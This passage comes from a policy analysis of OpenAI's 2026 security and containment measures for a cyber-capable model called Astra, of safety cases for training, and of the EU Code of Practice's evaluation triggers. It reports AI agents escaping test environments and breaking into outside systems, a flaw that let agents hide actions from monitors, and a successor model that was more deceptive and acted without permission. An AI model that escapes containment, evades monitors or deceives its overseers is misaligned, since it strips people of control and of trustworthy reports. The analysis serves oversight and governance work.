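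Experts also had Astra look for flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. It combined several previously unknown flaws into an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page. It also found a way for an ordinary user of the operating system to gain full control. These results are much better evidence than a benchmark score, because the targets were real systems that people had tried hard to secure.

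OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and 25 days later it decided that the model had reached it. OpenAI acted on the earlier, weaker signal, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. Waiting for proof would have left the model under the old controls for those 25 days.

### Theft and containment

OpenAI faced two dangers with Astra. An outsider or an employee might steal the weights, or the model itself might break into other systems during training or testing. The table sorts the measures in OpenAI's posts by how much each helps against either danger.

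| Measure | Against theft of the weights | Against the model's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger protection and encryption of the weights | Yes | Only if the model tries to copy itself |
| Fewer permanent access rights for staff and services | Yes | Yes |
| Cutting research systems off from the internet and from each other | Partly, by closing routes out for a large file | Yes |
| Sandboxes, which are closed environments for running code that the model writes | Little | Yes |
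| Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | Little, unless the thief works through the model | Yes |

Most of the public detail concerns the model's own actions, which is understandable after July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI failed to keep its agents inside their test environment, but that is little evidence of whether an intruder could get in and copy the weights.

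On 7 August, OpenAI listed weight protection and encryption among its new controls, but its posts of 18 August and 1 September don't describe them further. In the September post, OpenAI says serious harm from cyberattacks could come from malicious people using the model or from the model acting without authorisation. The safeguards it describes against malicious users are refusals, automated filters and checks on customers' accounts. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards would do little against someone with stolen weights.

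OpenAI may have done more to protect the weights than it has made public, since a detailed description would help a thief. The two dangers also overlap, because a model as good at hacking as Astra could attack the systems that store its own weights, or an intruder could trick it into doing so. The beta framework counted a model's ability to steal itself under the security in place at the time as one form of critical risk. The containment measures therefore give the weights some protection, even where OpenAI designed those measures for another purpose.

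### How long the pauses lasted and what they cost

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in the summer and autumn of 2026, for different reasons.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the July incident | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Two weeks after the incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | To strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
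| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | To meet new safety and security requirements |
| From 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | The possible Critical level |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Another escape, by a research model in training |

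OpenAI resumed research in stages under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still paused and that the company was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

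OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (the computation a model does to generate answers or actions). Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

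If Astra's training used a cluster like the one Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5, with 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, leaving it idle for the two-week pause would waste roughly $27 million to $67 million at $2 per processor-hour. Astra's cluster was probably larger, but OpenAI didn't leave all its processors idle, because it could use them for other work during the pause and continued with smaller-scale work afterwards. For a company of OpenAI's size, losing weeks to its competitors probably cost more than the computing time.

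### Did the security come first?

OpenAI strengthened its security after the dangerous checkpoints already existed. It tested Astra, concluded that the model might be Critical, and then paused the work that didn't meet the new requirements. The company had therefore been using some version of the model internally under weaker controls. OpenAI hasn't said when it saved the first checkpoint with these abilities, so outsiders can't calculate how long the exposure lasted.

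The older controls gave some protection. OpenAI had treated models as High since February, and version 2 requires the High security standard during development. OpenAI had also begun work on some of the new network controls before the August tests, in response to the July incident. But it wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks after that incident. If it was still defining them then, they can't have been ready for Astra's training.

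This reversed the order in version 2, under which OpenAI would specify a Critical standard and update the framework before it had a Critical model. On 18 August it still described the update as a future step. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet shown Astra to be Critical, and that its new requirements were the missing standard. That is a fair reading of the rule about halting development. But the company had known for almost 16 months that it would need the standard, and six months earlier it had released a model one level below Critical.

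The beta framework's forecasts were meant to prevent this. OpenAI says its decision of 7 August followed a few days of testing and expert opinion, and does not mention an earlier forecast. The company may have had one and not fully acted on it, or its forecasts may have missed the jump. Either way, it had days of warning rather than the six months in its own example.

OpenAI arguably couldn't have finished all the work in advance, because the best way to find out whether a sandbox can hold a highly capable hacker is to have one attack it. When OpenAI had teams of its own agents test its defences in September, they found flaws that its staff hadn't known about. The argument is much weaker for measures against theft. A company doesn't need a Critical model to encrypt its weights, require a second person's approval for access or limit how fast data can leave, so OpenAI could have had those measures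 in place from the first checkpoint.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI took a different approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI's paper applies the idea to training.

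OpenAI calls full safety cases a goal it is working towards. It accepts that an argument about an AI model will be hard to make as rigorous as one about an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. This is a serious difficulty for a case written before a training run, because the team has to use evidence from an existing model to argue about one that hasn't been trained yet.

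卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI wants the process to work. The training team writes the safety case. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, which includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case, OpenAI should pause every run that depends on that case.

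The dissenting report and the individual vetoes improve on leaving the decision to one executive, and a doubtful reviewer doesn't have to persuade the others. But everyone with a veto works for the company and has an interest in the run going ahead. Auditors and the board's safety committee would get access to the safety case to check it, but their checks help only if OpenAI acts on what they find.

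As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's internal use or release. They also leave out pretraining, so a team already has a finished pretrained model worth stealing by the time it must write its first safety case. The case must cover three technical subjects (alignment training, containment and monitoring), but protecting the weights from theft is not one of them.

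OpenAI could add weight security without changing the process much. A team would state which attackers might want the model if the run succeeded, explain what would stop each of them from copying it, and give evidence such as simulated attacks and access records. The team would still need to forecast the model's capabilities, but if the forecast was uncertain, it would have to show before training began that the security was good enough for the worse outcome. That would place the burden of proof earlier than Anthropic did in 2025.

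### What happened next

The September escape showed that the August controls had not been enough. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by IT之家, a research model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened security and cut off internet access.

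The same article describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a trial earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes. Outside reviewers need to be able to verify such fixes, because a safety case that relies on monitoring gives little assurance if agents can switch the monitoring off.

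OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without permission. GPT-6 Astra hadn't tried to break into surrounding systems in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of cases. Good results for one version evidently don't guarantee good results for the next, so each new run needs its own evidence.

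Thezvi wasn't sure the plan for safety cases would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried it out. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, was more critical. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he left and published an essay on 3 October arguing that AI companies are not nearly careful enough. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he says OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". He wants laboratories to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that no single human error can cause a disaster.

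OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and its pauses in August and September support that. Trial and error can work for containment when a failure is small and the company can shut the agents down, but it doesn't work for weight theft, because nobody can undo it. So Robinson's argument is even stronger for weight security than for the escapes he wrote about.

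In November the company extended its reviews beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. It also says frontier training should happen without live internet access. If OpenAI does this for every frontier run, it will close some of the routes a thief could use to steal a large file such as the model's weights, without first needing a test result.

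By 1 December, OpenAI had returned to the idea of a measured limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's leaders want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. OpenAI proposes to base the levels on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it is the loss in another form:

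perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so when loss falls from 2.00 to 1.95, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 7.0. The new measure therefore has the same weaknesses as effective compute estimated from loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

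Engineers can track perplexity throughout pretraining, as they can loss, so a perplexity limit could take effect before a dangerous checkpoint exists if developers had to prove their safeguards before crossing it. OpenAI also argues that shared standards would help careful companies, because it paused its own training and lost competitive ground without knowing whether other laboratories took similar precautions. But its proposed criteria for the first limit focus on whether people can monitor what the model does, so developers would need a separate criterion for how well they protect the weights.

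## The EU Code of Practice: evaluation triggers during development

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI set their testing intervals voluntarily, and all three later dropped them. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, legally obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess serious risks and protect their models from theft. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that offers developers one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires companies to test models during development but lets each company decide when.

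### Lighter tests at points the developer chooses

A company that signs the chapter promises to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The full assessment needs thorough elicitation and usually outside evaluators, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. Earlier in a model's life, the company promises to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at "appropriate trigger points". These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the standards of the full assessment. The Code lists six kinds of trigger (the examples here are illustrative):

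- time, such as every three months
- training compute, such as every fourfold increase
- development stages, such as the end of pretraining
- user access, such as the day staff outside the research team start using the model
- inference compute, such as a large increase in how long the model may reason before answering
- affordances, meaning what the model can reach or do, such as a new connection to the internet

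Companies may also use other kinds of triggers. Each company has to describe and justify its triggers in a written framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It can change the triggers, but it has to explain the change and send the office the new version within five business days of approving it.

If a lighter evaluation gives a worrying result, the company has to test more widely or carry out a full assessment. If the company then finds that the risk is unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, it must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. But the Code doesn't expressly require a company to pause training while it investigates.

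The Code also requires a "safety margin" that must allow for poor elicitation and for improvements after the test. This serves the same purpose as Anthropic's sixfold buffer, but the Code does not specify its size. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. For protecting weights, this forecast may be more useful than the triggers, because it can give the security team a date to work towards before the model exists.

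### Security without a test result

The security commitment applies "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It applies even if the company has not yet evaluated the model. Each company has to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, based on the capabilities it expects as well as those it has measured.

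At a minimum, the goal has to cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code describes the outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. RAND's SL3 should stop attackers of about this level. Insiders include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies hired as staff, and the AI model itself. The Code doesn't name states, but the goal also has to cover any other attackers the company expects.

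The Code's rule on insiders is stricter than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which two months earlier had stopped covering employees with access to the weights, but Anthropic still signed the Code.

For unreleased weights, the Code's measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and in transit
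- a review at least every six months of who and what may access the weights
- background checks on people who could obtain them

A company can replace any of these with something that achieves the same purpose. The register would be especially useful during training, when a company may save thousands of checkpoints. If someone steals weights, the company must tell the AI Office within five days of finding out, though the Code doesn't require it to tell the public.

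Two exceptions weaken the commitment during training. The first lets companies introduce the measures in stages "in line with the increase in model capabilities". This is reasonable for the first few checkpoints, which are worth little, but a developer that hasn't tested a checkpoint doesn't know which stage of security it needs. The evaluation gap therefore returns unless the developer bases the stages on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

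The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than a model anyone can download. Taken literally, the exemption covers early checkpoints too. If the best downloadable model matches the developer's previous model, a 90-day run that ends at 16 times its predecessor's effective compute would lose the exemption after about 5.6 days. But a raw checkpoint scores lower than its weights could after more training, so a developer that compared scores might treat a valuable checkpoint as exempt for weeks longer. Protecting the whole run from the start would be safer, and simpler than moving the weights to a more secure system partway through.

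### An example with two triggers

Suppose a signatory decides to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, as Anthropic once did, and also every three months. It starts the same 90-day run, spends another 60 days on post-training and releases the model on day 190.

| Day | What happens | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The company plans the run | Justify both triggers, forecast when a model will reach the next level of risk, and set a Security Goal |
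| 0 | Pretraining begins | Protect the weights, subject to the two exceptions; no test is due |
| 22.5 | Effective compute reaches 4 times the predecessor's | Run a lighter evaluation, and investigate further if the result is worrying |
| 90 | Effective compute reaches 16 times the predecessor's, and three months have passed | Run a lighter evaluation, which can serve both triggers |
| 150 | Post-training ends | No trigger applies, but the company has to start the full assessment soon to finish before release |
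| 180 | Another three months have passed | Run a lighter evaluation, reusing recent results that still apply |
| 190 | The company releases the model | Have the full assessment finished and give the AI Office a report on the model |

After release, the three-month trigger still applies. If the model is among the company's most capable on the market, the company must also update its report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

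Lighter evaluations are faster. If the test on day 22.5 takes two days, effective compute grows by a further factor of only 1.09 in that time, and a safety margin equivalent to 4.4 times the effective compute would be enough to avoid overshoot. But a quick test may elicit less of the model's ability. If the missed ability is equivalent to a factor of 1.5 in effective compute, the margin has to be about 6.5 times.

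If the two-day test gives a worrying result and the company keeps training during a four-week full assessment, it gets the answer on day 52.5, more than halfway through the run. A careful company would pause or raise its security on day 24.5, but the Code leaves that decision to the company.

Under this timetable, the company also runs no tests between days 22.5 and 90, or during the 60 days of post-training, when total compute may barely rise. It could fill both gaps by testing on days 45 and 120, but the Code requires those tests only if the company's triggers would not be "appropriate" without them.

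### The triggers that OpenAI and Google chose

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework the company keeps under the Code. In it, OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The summary sets no interval in time or compute and specifies no stage of training.

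Neither example would reliably lead to a test during pretraining. An updated model is released after its training, and a company needs some evidence before it has reason to believe a model has become more dangerous. OpenAI also applies the processes in this document to models it has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. The word "may" is weaker than the Code's wording, which is that signatories "will" run these tests. The full framework OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more definite triggers, but outsiders can't check them.

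OpenAI is clearer about unreleased weights. It says it encrypts them, monitors them continuously and controls access, for example by requiring approval from more than one person. It also restricts outgoing connections by default when it runs models. None of these measures depends on a test result. But OpenAI doesn't say in the summary which attackers they should stop, or whether they all apply from the first checkpoint.

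Google has also signed the Code. The triggers in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the first external release and the end of post-training. They are more definite than OpenAI's triggers but, like them, schedule no test during pretraining. For unreleased models, the framework sets no minimum level of security before the first full assessment.

The Code excuses a company from its security requirements only when people can already download a more capable model. It has no clause like Google DeepMind's, which accepts weaker security when other companies protect similar models no better.

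### Legal standing and enforcement

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as voluntary and confirms that it is adequate for showing compliance with the AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does. Under the Code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

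The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered model safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training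 data. By Mondaq's account, the requests didn't specifically cover tests during training, though the security questions could apply to unreleased weights.

In September the Commission said it was building secure environments to test advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said investigations were possible.

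This matters for the triggers because the Commission also depends on companies to tell it about tests during training. If the Commission didn't hear of agents attacking other companies until journalists reported the attacks, it would probably not notice that a company had missed a test. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on one possible remedy, in which outside evaluators would work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The topics include access to models that only staff use, and whether the evaluators should be there continuously or at intervals. Such evaluators could see whether a company had run its tests on time.

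### Should the law fix the interval?

Developers know their training plans and can choose evaluation triggers that fit those plans. A legal rule based on training compute might have missed GPT-5, but a developer could set a trigger for a new reinforcement learning method or a longer reasoning time. Developers could also avoid wasting evaluators' time on runs that are unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

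Fixed numbers in law also become outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In a 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the safety chapter warned that this limit might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. A fourfold interval would stay useful longer because it is measured from the last model tested, but it would still depend on a doubtful measure of effective compute.

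CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide how much risk they will accept but have to define their criteria in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Choosing triggers in advance has a similar benefit, since a company can't then skip a test merely because the result might be inconvenient. The benefit is small if the trigger is as vague as "a reason to believe" that something has changed, because the company then decides each time whether the trigger has been met.

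The main argument for a fixed interval is that outsiders could check it and all competitors would face it. When companies choose their own triggers, the one that tests least often loses the least time. Based on their public documents, OpenAI and Google seem to have used this freedom so far to set triggers mostly around release, which is late for preventing theft. A common interval would also be harder for a company to abandon than its own policy. It needn't burden the whole industry, since the experts who led the drafting expected these rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies.

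A legal minimum would keep most advantages of both approaches. The AI Office could require a lighter evaluation at least every 30 days during a frontier training run and at the end of each stage, and let developers add triggers for compute, new methods or new tools. Calendar dates and stages are easy to verify and don't depend on estimates of effective compute. In the 90-day example, this would add tests on days 30 and 60, and on day 120 during post-training. Automated tests at those points would cost little compared with the run.

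The European Commission might not need a new law to set a minimum standard for evaluation triggers. In October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how companies should interpret the Code's rules on responsibility for risk. It could publish similar guidance on what counts as an "appropriate" trigger. Companies could still try to comply in another way, but they would have to explain to the AI Office why testing less often was enough.
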